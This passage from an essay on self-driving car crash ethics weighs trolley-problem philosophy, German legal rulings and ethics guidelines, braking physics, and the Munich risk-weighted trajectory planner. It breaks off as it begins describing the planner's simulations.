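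That example suits cars rather well. Thomson's complaint would have some force against a driver who accepts cars killing lone pedestrians but would never buy one that might kill its passenger. It has less force against a rule that applies to everyone who walks down a street, because the rule's supporters could also be killed under it.

Thomson withdrew permission only from the bystander. In the same paper, she described a motorist whose brakes fail with five people in the street ahead. He can carry on, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and die. Thomson wrote that if he "simply takes his hands off the wheel" he kills the five, and can't claim that he merely let them die. She thought he must turn. According to Kamm, she also thought he would treat the five unjustly if he could turn towards his own death and didn't. On Thomson's final view, a car with failed brakes should probably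 swerve, so anyone who cites her paper against swerving has to show that the car's maker is a bystander.

Kamm describes an intermediate case in which the driver has been thrown clear of the trolley and lands beside a switch. If he leaves the switch alone, he will at that moment only be letting the five die, but he will also become their killer, because he set the trolley going. Kamm believes it is permissible for him to turn the switch. The maker of a self-driving car is in a similar position, because it put the car on the road but is not aboard when the car encounters the five.

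But she also doubts that a driver has to turn. She doesn't think he treats the five unjustly if they will die largely because of factors beyond his control and he refuses to deliberately kill another person. Her reasoning fits a car that was driving faultlessly until five people stepped out. It would make the swerve optional, which a driver may find comfortable, but this is awkward for a programmer, who has to specify what the car does.

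Kamm also thinks that even a driver may save the five only in certain ways. The driver may not press a button that drops a man from a bridge into the trolley's path, or set off a bomb that stops the trolley but kills a bystander with a fragment. If she is right, even the narrower rule that Foot's argument supports must limit how a car saves the five, and at most the car may steer away from them.

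Lawlor (2022) points out in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that the trolley problem is about why our responses to two similar cases seem to conflict, not about what to do in a single case. One such puzzle is how someone could want the trolley diverted but not want cars to swerve. One possible explanation is that the people in the five-or-one car case, unlike Foot's workmen, may be where they are for different reasons.

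### How the people came to be in danger

*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* argues that distinguishing people who are involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not is better, both ethically and in practice, than only minimising harm. The paper develops this distinction from Foot's and Thomson's work.

People can be involved because they are at fault, like the five who run out against a red light, or through no fault of their own, because they are on a part of the road where cars drive. Someone on the pavement has kept out of the way, and pavements exist partly so that people can do that. If cars may mount the pavement whenever there are more people in the road, pedestrians can no longer avoid this danger by being careful.

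The planner could multiply the risk to an uninvolved person by a weight that reflects how much this should matter. In the earlier example, where the straight path scored 3.0 and the swerve 0.9, the car would swerve if the weight were below about 3.3 and stay in its lane if it were higher. If the car were certain to kill everyone in whichever path it took, the weight would have to exceed five to keep it in its lane. A weight of four would therefore make the car hit the five people in the first situation and spare them in the second. Anyone who thinks a car may never turn on an uninvolved person rejects the use of weights, and would keep the car in its lane even with fifty people ahead.

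The argument is that if somebody must bear a danger, it should be the people who created it. One could object that the penalty for crossing on red is a small fine, not death, but the argument doesn't depend on the five deserving to die.

The bigger problem is that a car's software will rarely be able to determine why people are in the road. It may detect five people in the lane, and perhaps that their light is red, but they might be drunk students, small children following a teacher, or paramedics kneeling beside a casualty. A rule based on position is much easier to program than one based on fault, but it treats the paramedics the same as the students. And if the brakes fail while five people are crossing on green, none of the pedestrians is at fault.

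### The hijacked plane

German lawyers usually approach the question through a court case about hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power where innocent people were on board, relying on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. According to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving's summary of the ruling, the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because doing so would degrade those sacrificed to mere instruments.

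"Instruments" is a strange word for the passengers, because a missile would protect the people on the ground just as well if the plane had no passengers. The air force doesn't need them for anything, so by the test that Thomson considered, it isn't using them. The court's idea must be broader, and seems to be that the state may not accept some innocent people's deaths in exchange for other people's safety. If so, it also covers the pedestrian at the roadside, even though the swerving car doesn't need that person either.

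In one way, swerving the car is harder to defend than firing the missile. The court would not allow the state to kill passengers who would probably have died within minutes anyway, whereas the person at the roadside would have lived if the car had not swerved.

The ruling has limits. It didn't protect the hijackers, so it is compatible with the view that people who create a danger may have to bear it, although pedestrians who cross on red are far less culpable than hijackers. The court also left open how criminal law should treat a pilot who fired anyway, much as Welzel had separated whether the railway official acted wrongly from whether he was to blame. And the court was ruling on what the state may authorise, not on what a manufacturer may do, though a statute that required cars to swerve would presumably face the same objection.

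### What the German commission decided

In 2017, the Ethics Commission tried to apply this reasoning to cars, four years before Germany passed a statute on autonomous driving. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the same court, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

In its eighth rule, the commission held that choices between one human life and another depend on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people affected. It concluded that nobody can standardise these choices or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It also distinguished, as Kirchmair later did, between excusing a driver after the event and writing a general instruction beforehand.

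The commission's ninth rule prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." It also forbids people involved in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing those who are not.

In explaining its position in section 1.6 of its report, the commission accepted that a program might aim to minimize the number of people injured or killed, provided that this reduced the risk to every road user equally. Such a program would have been in the victims' interest before anyone knew who they would be. The commission compared it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

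It then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It called any killing by an autonomous vehicle wrong "without exception", and said that nobody has a duty to die for others, even if there is no other way to save them. But it thought a different answer might be right if several people are already in imminent danger and all that matters is to save as many innocent people as possible. The members could not reach a consensus on this point and recommended further study.

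Programming a car from these statements is difficult. A car programmed to minimise deaths will turn towards the one person whenever five are in its lane. Its makers have then standardised a choice between lives, which the eighth rule discourages, and the result looks exactly like the offsetting that the ninth rule prohibits.

One way to reconcile them is to judge the program separately from the deaths it causes. The commission suggested something like this using the example of airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills somebody, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected of it. So perhaps it is permissible to sell a car that swerves, although each death it causes remains a wrong. The trouble with the comparison is that the airbag has malfunctioned, while the car that swerves into the person at the roadside is doing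 what its makers designed it to do.

Alternatively, the ban on offsetting might protect only people whom the car does not yet threaten. The skidding car could then spare the five, while the car in the original example would have to stay in its lane. This is probably the most sensible position to take from the report, and it fits the closing words of the ninth rule. But the commission did not limit general programming in this way. It was also least sure about cases where everyone is already in danger, even though a rule of saving the most people is easiest to defend there.

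Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, gave another explanation in *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, a Technical University of Munich interview about the guidelines. He said the people on the hijacked plane are real and identifiable, whereas general programming reduces casualties without anyone knowing or classifying the victims beforehand. He added that the number of people harmed is not all that matters, and that a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several.

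Ordering the death of a person in front of you is different from writing a rule that will one day kill somebody, but this difference doesn't separate the two cases as neatly as Lütge suggests. The Aviation Security Act was a general rule too. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be on which plane, and its supporters could have argued that it lowered everybody's risk of dying in an attack. That argument might even have been easier to make than the one for swerving, since passengers on a hijacked plane had so little left to lose. The court struck the power down anyway. If it were enough that nobody could name the victims when the rule was written, the court should have upheld it.

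A minister would have had to look at an actual plane and give the order, whereas nobody looks at the pedestrian before the car turns. But the car's sensors do detect an actual person, and it seems odd that a killing should become easier to justify because no human was paying attention.

Lütge did not fully follow his own explanation either. He imagined a child appearing ahead of a car on a narrow path, with a cliff face on one side and a drop on the other. He said programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as hard as possible. Yet nobody can identify that driver in advance any more than the pedestrian. The commission's reason was that the user of a car is "established in advance in his role", and that nobody may impose on him a duty to give up his life. This argument about passengers doesn't justify giving less protection to a person standing at the roadside,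 who never got into a car, than to the driver.

### What opponents would build, and what it costs

Someone who objects to steering into a person who was safe would have the car stay in its lane and brake. A speaker in Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?* describes a machine that might allow people to come to harm but would never drive into one person's lane to spare five. Someone persuaded by Taurek could have the car choose at random. Doggett attributes a compromise, a weighted lottery, to the philosopher Jens Timmermann. It would give the five a five in six chance of being saved and the one a one in six chance. Scanlon rejects it because he thinks that once everybody's claim has been fully counted in favour of the larger group, there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck".

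The table shows the average number of deaths per crash if everyone whom the car hits dies.

| What the car does | Five in the lane, one at the side | One in the lane, five at the side | Skidding car that must turn towards five or one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares the greater number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays in its lane and brakes | 5 | 1 | No answer without a further rule |
| Tosses a coin | 3 | 3 | 3 |
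| Holds a weighted lottery | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the original case, staying in lane kills four more people than swerving, and tossing a coin to decide kills two more on average. But staying in lane causes no extra deaths when the larger group is at the side. If the two arrangements were equally common, a car that always stayed in its lane would kill three people per crash on average, the same as a car that tossed a coin. However, with five people on the pavement and one in the road, the coin toss would send the car onto the pavement half the time, which neither someone trying to save the most lives nor someone trying to protect uninvolved people could want.

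Braking reduces the additional casualties from staying in the lane, because it gives the people there some chance of escape. With the planner's scores of 3.0 and 0.9, staying adds 2.1 casualties instead of four. People who would normally keep the car in its lane can also let the skidding car spare the five, and their rule then leads to additional deaths only when the larger group is straight ahead.

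Opponents of the trade may also say that the number of lives lost was never meant to decide the matter. Kamm describes a constraint against harming people as taking priority over the greater good, not merely as one factor to weigh against it. That view becomes harder to accept as the numbers rise. With fifty people in the lane, following the constraint means 49 more deaths than swerving would. Anyone who would let the car swerve to save fifty people, but not to save five, is giving the life of the person at the roadside a weight somewhere between five and fifty lives.

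## The case that cars should not be built around this choice

Many people who work on self-driving cars think the five-or-one case is a distraction. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* complains that journalists, regulators and academics ask the "who to kill" question more than any other. One influential working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez argue that these dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy.

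A case can be contrived because it almost never happens, or because no real car would have enough information to choose well. The second is the stronger objection to building cars around this choice.

### How often it would happen

In *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*, Karl Iagnemma, who led the self-driving company Motional, argues that drivers almost never face a real trolley problem. A driver would have to notice the coming crash early enough to consider another path and still have time to take it, and the only other path would have to involve another fatal collision. Iagnemma calls this combination "vanishingly unlikely" and says that such collisions never appear in the news or in court decisions. He expects automation to make them even rarer, because a car that reacts faster than a person and is never drunk will often avoid the crash.

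News reports and court judgments are weak evidence of how often drivers face a choice between hitting five people and hitting one. They record whom a car hit but seldom whom it would have hit on another path, which a driver who had half a second to react probably doesn't know either.

In August 2026, David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, called the dilemma a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) ("Self-driving cars will never choose who lives and dies"). He argued that, in theory, a self-driving car could never get into a situation where an accident is unavoidable. Caradisiac questioned this claim.

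The doubt is fair, because a car can drive slowly enough to stop for anything it can see, but it can't allow for everybody who might step out from behind a parked van unless it crawls. Nyholm and Smids (2016) point out in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that cars are heavy and fast, so even one with perfect sensors will sometimes hit something that suddenly changes direction. Early in 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. The child was okay, according to The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*, and federal regulators began an investigation. So Twohig can reasonably claim, at most, that when these cars hit someone, there is very rarely another person they could have hit instead.

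Nobody seems to have counted the crashes in which a self-driving car had two harmful options. The American insurers' road safety institute found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents* ("3.1 times fewer accidents"). Six months earlier, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) had answered "We don't know". But even an undisputed crash rate wouldn't show how many of the cars had two harmful options. Counting them would mean reconstructing each crash and simulating the paths the car did not take.

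Waymo's 200 million miles are far too few to show how often cars face this choice. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports that the United States had 39,254 road deaths in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles would produce two or three deaths. Suppose, as a guess, that one road death in a thousand happens when the vehicle could have gone another way and killed somebody else. A fleet with the human death rate would then have one such death about every 84 billion miles, while the country would have about 39 a year. A company could therefore truthfully report that its cars had never faced the choice, even if the country still might need a rule for it.

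### What braking can do

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich expects dilemmas to be rare because a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in one, and a car going too fast to avoid one is unlikely to have enough control to choose. Keeling (2019) discusses this argument in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*.

Physics supports Himmelreich's argument in towns, but not on faster roads. Braking and steering share a car's limited tyre grip. On dry asphalt, full grip can slow a car or push it sideways at roughly *a* = 7.8 metres per second squared. A car travelling at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres of road to stop, and about *v*√(2*w*/*a*) metres to move *w* metres to the side. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the distance needed to stop but only doubles the distance needed to swerve.

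| Speed | Road needed to move 2 metres sideways | Road needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 10 metres | 12 metres |
| 100 km/h | 20 metres | 49 metres |

At 50 km/h, a car has a choice only if the five people appear between about 10 and 12 metres ahead. If they are closer, it can't swerve in time, and if they are further away, it can stop. At 100 km/h, that range is 20 to 49 metres. These figures leave out any delay in the sensors and brakes, and the distance the car needs to straighten up after swerving.

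Braking also makes impact speed part of the choice. Suppose the five appear 10 metres in front of a car doing 50 km/h. If the car stays in its lane and brakes fully, it hits them at about 22 km/h, a speed most pedestrians survive. If it swerves, it has less grip left for braking and hits the one person at 31 km/h or more. At 100 km/h, with the five 30 metres away, the two impact speeds are about 62 and 65 km/h. Either would often be fatal, so the number of people hit matters as much as in the original example.

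*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* makes the boldest claim for braking. It argues from vehicle dynamics that in the real world a car's best emergency stop will always be the best response to such a case. That is probably close to true on city streets, where pedestrians are most likely to be in the road, but it looks too strong for a country road at 100 km/h. Even in town, someone who counts injuries as well as deaths could object that the braking car hurts five people instead of one.

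Lawlor reaches a similar rule by moral argument. He thinks a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving would put others at risk, and that even people who would divert the trolley should accept this rule.

### Swerving by mistake

A car programmed to swerve into one person to save five will also do so when it has misjudged the situation. It might misidentify mannequins as pedestrians, or miscalculate its stopping distance and swerve when it could have stopped. Braking because of such an error usually only annoys the passengers, although it can cause a rear-end collision. Swerving because of one kills the person at the roadside without saving anyone.

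Suppose the cars make *F* mistakes of this kind for every real five-or-one case, each time with a real person standing where the car would swerve. For every real case, cars that swerve will kill 1 + *F* people, and cars that stay in their lanes will kill five. Swerving therefore saves lives only if *F* is less than four.

Allowing four mistakes for every real case is a strict limit, because real cases are so rare. If they happen once in 84 billion miles, the cars can make this mistake at most once in 21 billion miles, about a hundred times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by August 2026. No company could confirm such a low error rate by test driving. Engineers could instead program the cars to swerve only when the software estimates a very high probability that the case is real. But the software would have only a fraction of a second to reach that estimate, so the cars would probably stay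 in their lane in most real cases too.

I find this the most persuasive objection to programming cars to swerve. Defenders of the greater-number rule ought to accept it, because it is also based on how many lives are saved.

 It doesn't apply to the skidding car, which has no harmless default.

### A car that keeps its legal duties

Critics of the dilemma still have to tell the car what to do. Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, developed a detailed proposal for this with collaborators at Ford. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the project grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of whether that policy applies to automated driving.

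*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) treats driving as a social contract. Road users owe one another a duty of care, which legislators and courts have spelled out over many years. A car that keeps this duty has done everything ethics requires, even if it doesn't produce the best outcome for society. Above all, the car may not breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another.

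The law does let drivers break traffic rules to avoid a collision. American courts recognise a defence of necessity, and a Texas court held that leaving a lane is no offence if it is prudent to do so to avoid a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues build this into the trajectory planner with zones around the car. One zone marks the minimum distance that the car owes to others, and a much smaller one marks a collision. Anyone who enters the larger zone, or whom the planner expects to enter it, becomes the "imminent hazard". If a collision with the hazard is coming, the planner looks for a path in this order:

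1. a path that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps its distance from everybody;
2. a path that avoids the collision and obeys the code, but comes too close to the hazard;
3. a path that avoids the collision by breaking the code, provided that it brings nobody else into the zone and the car can soon return to legal driving or a safe state;
4. failing all of these, the hardest braking and steering that will soften the collision without involving anybody else.

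Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and comes back. If another vehicle is approaching in that lane, the self-driving car stays on its own side and brakes as hard as it can.

In the five-or-one case, this car would brake in its lane rather than steer into the person at the roadside, who isn't part of the hazard, even if there were fifty people ahead instead of five. The zone also applies to objects, so the car presumably wouldn't steer into a concrete wall to save the five either. This protects its passengers without a specific rule for them.

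D'Amato and colleagues say that developers can apply these principles with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". That is too optimistic, because they have taken a side in the debate by choosing, in effect, the stay-in-lane rule. The necessity defence depends on weighing the harm a driver avoids against the harm he causes. They replace this with a stricter rule that treats collisions alike however many people they kill. They cite Thomson's 1985 paper in support, but in that paper Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley.

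The size of the zone matters too. Under these rules, the car must hit the pedestrian rather than pass too close to an oncoming driver, even if it wouldn't hit the driver. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious zone could rule out useful evasive manoeuvres. But a smaller zone lets the car put the oncoming driver in more danger for the pedestrian's sake, so whoever sets its size decides how much risk one person must bear for another.

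The rules also don't settle what the skidding car should do, since the five and the one are both hazards already. Still, the proposal has advantages. Other people can predict what the car will do, the car doesn't have to estimate how many people will die, and it never swerves into somebody at the roadside because of a miscount.

### Whether imaginary cases are any use

Keeling argues that trolley cases would matter even if they never happened on the road. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but we can still learn a good deal about real gases from the law. In the same way, an imaginary case can isolate one moral consideration from the rest.

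In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do this, but Keeling thinks it would be permissible to brake instead. It therefore seems to matter whether a car does harm or merely allows it, and engineers could apply that conclusion to very different cases.

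Keeling's example is a good one, but it doesn't quite refute De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez. They had written that avoiding harm is a driver's main safety goal, and Keeling treats this as the claim that nothing else matters morally. The comparison with gases also overstates the similarity, because physicists have measured how far real gases depart from the ideal law, while nobody has a similar way to check whether a verdict about certain death still holds for a 60 per cent chance of injury.

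Trolley cases contain no probabilities. This worries Nyholm and Smids, who call reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. Keeling answers that a car dealing with risk still needs a value for each possible outcome, and that trolley cases can help determine those values.

He is right about that, but values alone don't determine what a car does. In the earlier planner example, the car gave every life equal weight both times, yet it swerved if it added up everybody's risk and stayed in its lane if it counted only the risk to the person in the greatest danger. We can't use trolley cases to decide which method is fairer, because in those cases everyone in the car's path is certain to die.

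Both sides agree that developers can't ignore crashes. Nyholm and Smids say that failing to program a car for them would neglect a moral duty, and *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* adds that the car will react in some way whether or not anyone planned it. Keeling concedes that engineers can't simply program the answers to trolley cases into a car, since this would require software that follows explicit rules and knows exactly who is in the road. He wants the cases to inform the design process, a much smaller role than many of their critics have feared.

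### Passing a cyclist

Developers prefer to talk about overall safety. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, envisions massive safety gains and said, "We want to be the world's most trusted driver," in an interview published by Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026). Waymo has also built ReD, a simulation of a careful human driver, and compares its cars' reactions with ReD's to help them avoid collisions (Servan, 2026).

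Other critics of the dilemma want better tests of cars' everyday judgement. We presume that people who pass a driving test have the common sense to behave well in new situations. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* argues that we probably shouldn't presume the same of cars, and considers how to test them for common sense.

Tests like these are useful, but avoiding a crash is good for everybody involved, whereas ordinary driving also includes conflicts in which making one person safer puts another in more danger. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, with traffic approaching in the other lane. Passing close endangers the cyclist, while moving out towards the oncoming lane endangers the car's passengers and the people in the other cars. The table gives invented figures for deaths in a billion such passes.

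| Gap left to the cyclist | Cyclists killed | People in cars killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 metre | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 1.5 metres | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| 1.8 metres | 6 | 35 | 41 |

Whoever sets the gap a car leaves when passing a cyclist is deciding roughly how many cyclists and how many motorists will die, even though no single pass looks like a dilemma and almost all of them end with nobody hurt. In 2019 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan called this kind of choice a statistical trolley dilemma. It also arises in setting a car's position in its lane or its following distance.

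The objections to the five-or-one case have little force against the choice of how to distribute risk when a car passes a cyclist. That choice is common, it involves probabilities from the start, and braking doesn't avoid it. Krügel and Uhl argue that self-driving cars distribute risk between people in regular traffic, whether or not anyone intends it, and that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" can't remove the ethical questions. The mini-trolley problems that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy described are choices of this kind.

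Engineers have been making such choices for years. A patent issued in 2014 to Dmitri Dolgov and Chris Urmson, who then worked on Google's self-driving cars, describes a self-driving car in the middle lane with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. The self-driving car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. This may well be safer overall, but over millions of miles people in small cars, whom nobody consulted, would probably have slightly more crashes.

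The car could also wait behind the cyclist. If waiting for a clear road took ten seconds each time, it would delay passengers by about 317 years in total over a billion passes and prevent nearly all the deaths. Even at the safest gap in the table, 26 people die, and together they would probably have lived about a thousand more years. So waiting seems worthwhile, although each passenger would notice only the delay.

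Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about an easier case. A car is behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, and the passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty, but the car would have to cross a solid double yellow line to overtake. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the line. The car designed by D'Amato and colleagues would probably stay behind the cyclist, since it may break an explicit traffic rule only when a collision is imminent. D'Amato and colleagues admit that strict compliance may make cars slower than human drivers, and suggest that developers ask regulators to change rules that don't improve safety.

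When traffic is coming the other way, someone who wants to save the most lives would have the car leave a gap of 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist. This is easier to defend than swerving into a person at the roadside, because everybody on the road already bears some risk and the car isn't endangering anybody who was safe. But cyclists are an identifiable group, like the people who usually walk alone, and they could point out that a gap of 1.8 metres would halve their deaths and that most of the danger comes from the cars. Anyone who thinks that the people who bring the danger should bear more of it has a reason to choose 1.8 metres, even though it would lead to 15 more deaths in every billion passes.

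## What happens when the preference is programmed or trained

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) gives the formulas for a trajectory planner that weighs the risk to everybody on the road. Anyone can use them to work out roughly what the car would do with five people ahead and one at the side. If a system has instead learned its preferences from people's judgments or recordings of their driving, somebody has to test it to find out what it would do.

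### How the Munich planner measures risk

The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user. It then sorts the paths into four levels, from best to worst: valid paths, paths that are too risky, paths on which it expects a collision, and paths that the car physically can't drive. It scores only the paths in the best level that isn't empty.

Risk is again probability times harm, or *R* = *p* × *H*. A neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that prediction is. The planner then uses these predictions to calculate *p*, the chance that the car and the other road user will be in the same place at the same time.

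*H* runs from 0, when nobody is hurt, to 1, the greatest possible harm. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes each party's speed. For party A in a collision with party B, the change is

Δ*v* = *m*ʙ ÷ (*m*ᴀ + *m*ʙ) × √(*v*ᴀ² + *v*ʙ² − 2*v*ᴀ*v*ʙ cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert such changes into the probability of a serious injury, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. They use that probability as *H*. The curves ignore age and sex, as the German commission wanted, and the researchers deliberately left open whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

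A path is too risky if its risk exceeds a threshold called the maximum acceptable risk. The car may take such a path only when it has no path within the threshold. The threshold could therefore determine whether the car overtakes a cyclist or waits. Speed limits already trade safety against travel time in a similar way, but nobody has had to state the acceptable risk as a number. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) made a first attempt at setting that number by comparing self-driving cars with other ways of travelling. It also found in simulations that lower thresholds can reduce risk.

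When no valid path is left, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and scores paths by risk alone. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a penalty for leaving the lane was enough to make the car hit the five. A penalty for discomfort or delay couldn't have that effect in this planner when no valid path is left.

### Four terms and three weights

According to Geisslinger and colleagues, no single principle is enough for distributing risk fairly, so their score combines four terms. For *n* road users, they are:

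- total risk: (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) ÷ *n*
- inequality: the difference between two people's risks, averaged over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs
- worst harm: the largest *H* that anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least 1
- responsibility: *r*₁*R*₁ + *r*₂*R*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ, where each *r* is at least 0 and less than 1, and is higher for people who are more responsible for the danger

The planner multiplies the first three terms by the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ and adds the results. It then subtracts the responsibility term, also multiplied by *w*₁, so that the risk to people who caused the danger counts for less.

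They had good reason not to rely on one term. A car that minimized only total risk could put one person in extreme danger to make several others slightly safer. If it minimized only the differences in risk between people, a path certain to kill everybody would get a perfect score.

Suppose the empty car from the original example has a 50 per cent chance of hitting each of the five if it goes straight, and is certain to hit the one person if it swerves. Let *H* be 0.8 for anyone it hits. Going straight then gives each of the five a risk of 0.4, and swerving gives the one a risk of 0.8. Six people make 15 pairs. In five of those pairs, one person is in danger and the other is safe, whichever way the car goes. Leaving responsibility aside for now, the terms are:

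| Term | Going straight | Swerving | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 5 × 0.4 ÷ 6 = 0.333 | 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.133 | Swerving |
| Inequality | 5 × 0.4 ÷ 15 = 0.133 | 5 × 0.8 ÷ 15 = 0.267 | Going straight |
| Worst harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | Neither |

Swerving improves the total-risk term by 0.2 and worsens the inequality term by 0.133, so the car stays in its lane if the weight on inequality is more than 1.5 times the weight on total risk. A car with equal weights would swerve, while a car with twice as much weight on inequality would stay in its lane and hit the five. Both cars would run the same software, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise both as distributing risk fairly.

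Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example, but they don't recommend any particular weights. They would like society to agree on them, but accept that countries or even individuals may want different ones. Users of the public version of the code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, can choose between "ethical", "ego" and "standard" weights by changing one word in a command.

This example assumes that the planner sorts both paths into the same level, which may not be true. The car is certain to hit somebody if it swerves, but might not if it goes straight. If the planner classed the swerve as an expected collision and the straight path as merely too risky, it would discard the swerve before comparing any scores, and the car would hit the five whatever the weights were.

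The tie on worst harm is also easily broken. Given the braking figures, a swerving car would probably hit the one person harder than it would have hit the five. The worst-harm term would then favour going straight, and would do so just as strongly with fifty people in the lane, because it depends only on the harm to the person who could suffer the most. It also doesn't account for how likely that harm is.

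### Who counts as a road user

More strangely, people who are in no danger can change the result through the inequality term. Suppose the planner counts the empty car as a seventh road user, with almost no risk, and a woman watching from across the street as an eighth.

| Road users counted | Total risk (straight / swerve) | Inequality (straight / swerve) | The car goes straight if |
|---|---|---|---|
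| The six people | 0.333 / 0.133 | 0.133 / 0.267 | inequality weighs over 1.5 times as much as total risk |
| And the empty car | 0.286 / 0.114 | 0.190 / 0.229 | inequality weighs over 4.5 times as much |
| And the woman across the street | 0.250 / 0.100 | 0.214 / 0.200 | never, on these two terms |

Each additional safe person makes five new pairs with someone in danger if the car goes straight, but only one if it swerves. The inequality term therefore changes from favouring going straight with six road users to favouring swerving with eight. The woman across the street has no stake in the outcome, and it is hard to think of a moral reason why her presence should cause the person at the roadside to die. An engineer could avoid the problem by leaving out anyone who is safe on every path, but then somebody has to decide how small a risk counts as safe.

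People inside vehicles raise the opposite problem. The planner assigns one risk to each road user, and its harm formula includes the vehicle's mass and speed, the angle of the collision and the point of impact, but not the number of people on board. A car carrying five people therefore counts as one road user, while five pedestrians count as five.

Suppose the five are sitting in a stalled car instead of standing in the road, still with a risk of 0.4 each, and the one at the roadside still has a risk of 0.8. The planner gives a car the same weight however many people are in it, so it compares 0.4 with 0.8 and drives into the car. If it counted people, it would compare 2.0 with 0.8 and swerve. Ignoring the number of passengers may be excusable, since sensors can't reliably count them in another vehicle. But it means the planner follows the greater-number rule only when everybody is on foot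 or riding alone, even though the first term is meant to minimise total risk.

### Making people answer for the danger

The planner assigns responsibility by calculating the area each road user can reach without breaking traffic rules. Someone who collides with the car outside that area is responsible to some degree. A driver who runs into the vehicle in front also carries a little responsibility. Motor vehicles do too, however well they are driven, because their mass and speed create most of the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will also discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop.

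But the printed formula has a flaw. The total-risk term is an average and the responsibility term is a sum, so with six people, ignoring the weight, the planner multiplies each person's risk by 1/6 − *r*. If *r* is above one sixth, that number is negative, and the planner would give a better score to a path that puts the responsible person in more danger. The researchers clearly didn't intend this, because they say the planner should never try to raise anyone's risk without some benefit. Dividing the responsibility term by *n* as well would fix it.

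With that correction, suppose the five have run out against a red light. If the planner weighs only total risk and responsibility, the car stays in its lane once *r* is above 0.6 for each of them. An *r* of 0.6 has the same effect as counting the risk to the person at the roadside two and a half times. If the planner also weighs inequality, as heavily as total risk, the threshold falls to 0.2. So even a modest penalty for jaywalking could decide whether the car hits the five, and Geisslinger and colleagues haven't said how large the penalty should be for any offence. They also concede that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

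### What the simulations tested

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. They compared their planner with a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a "standard" planner, which doesn't consider risk.

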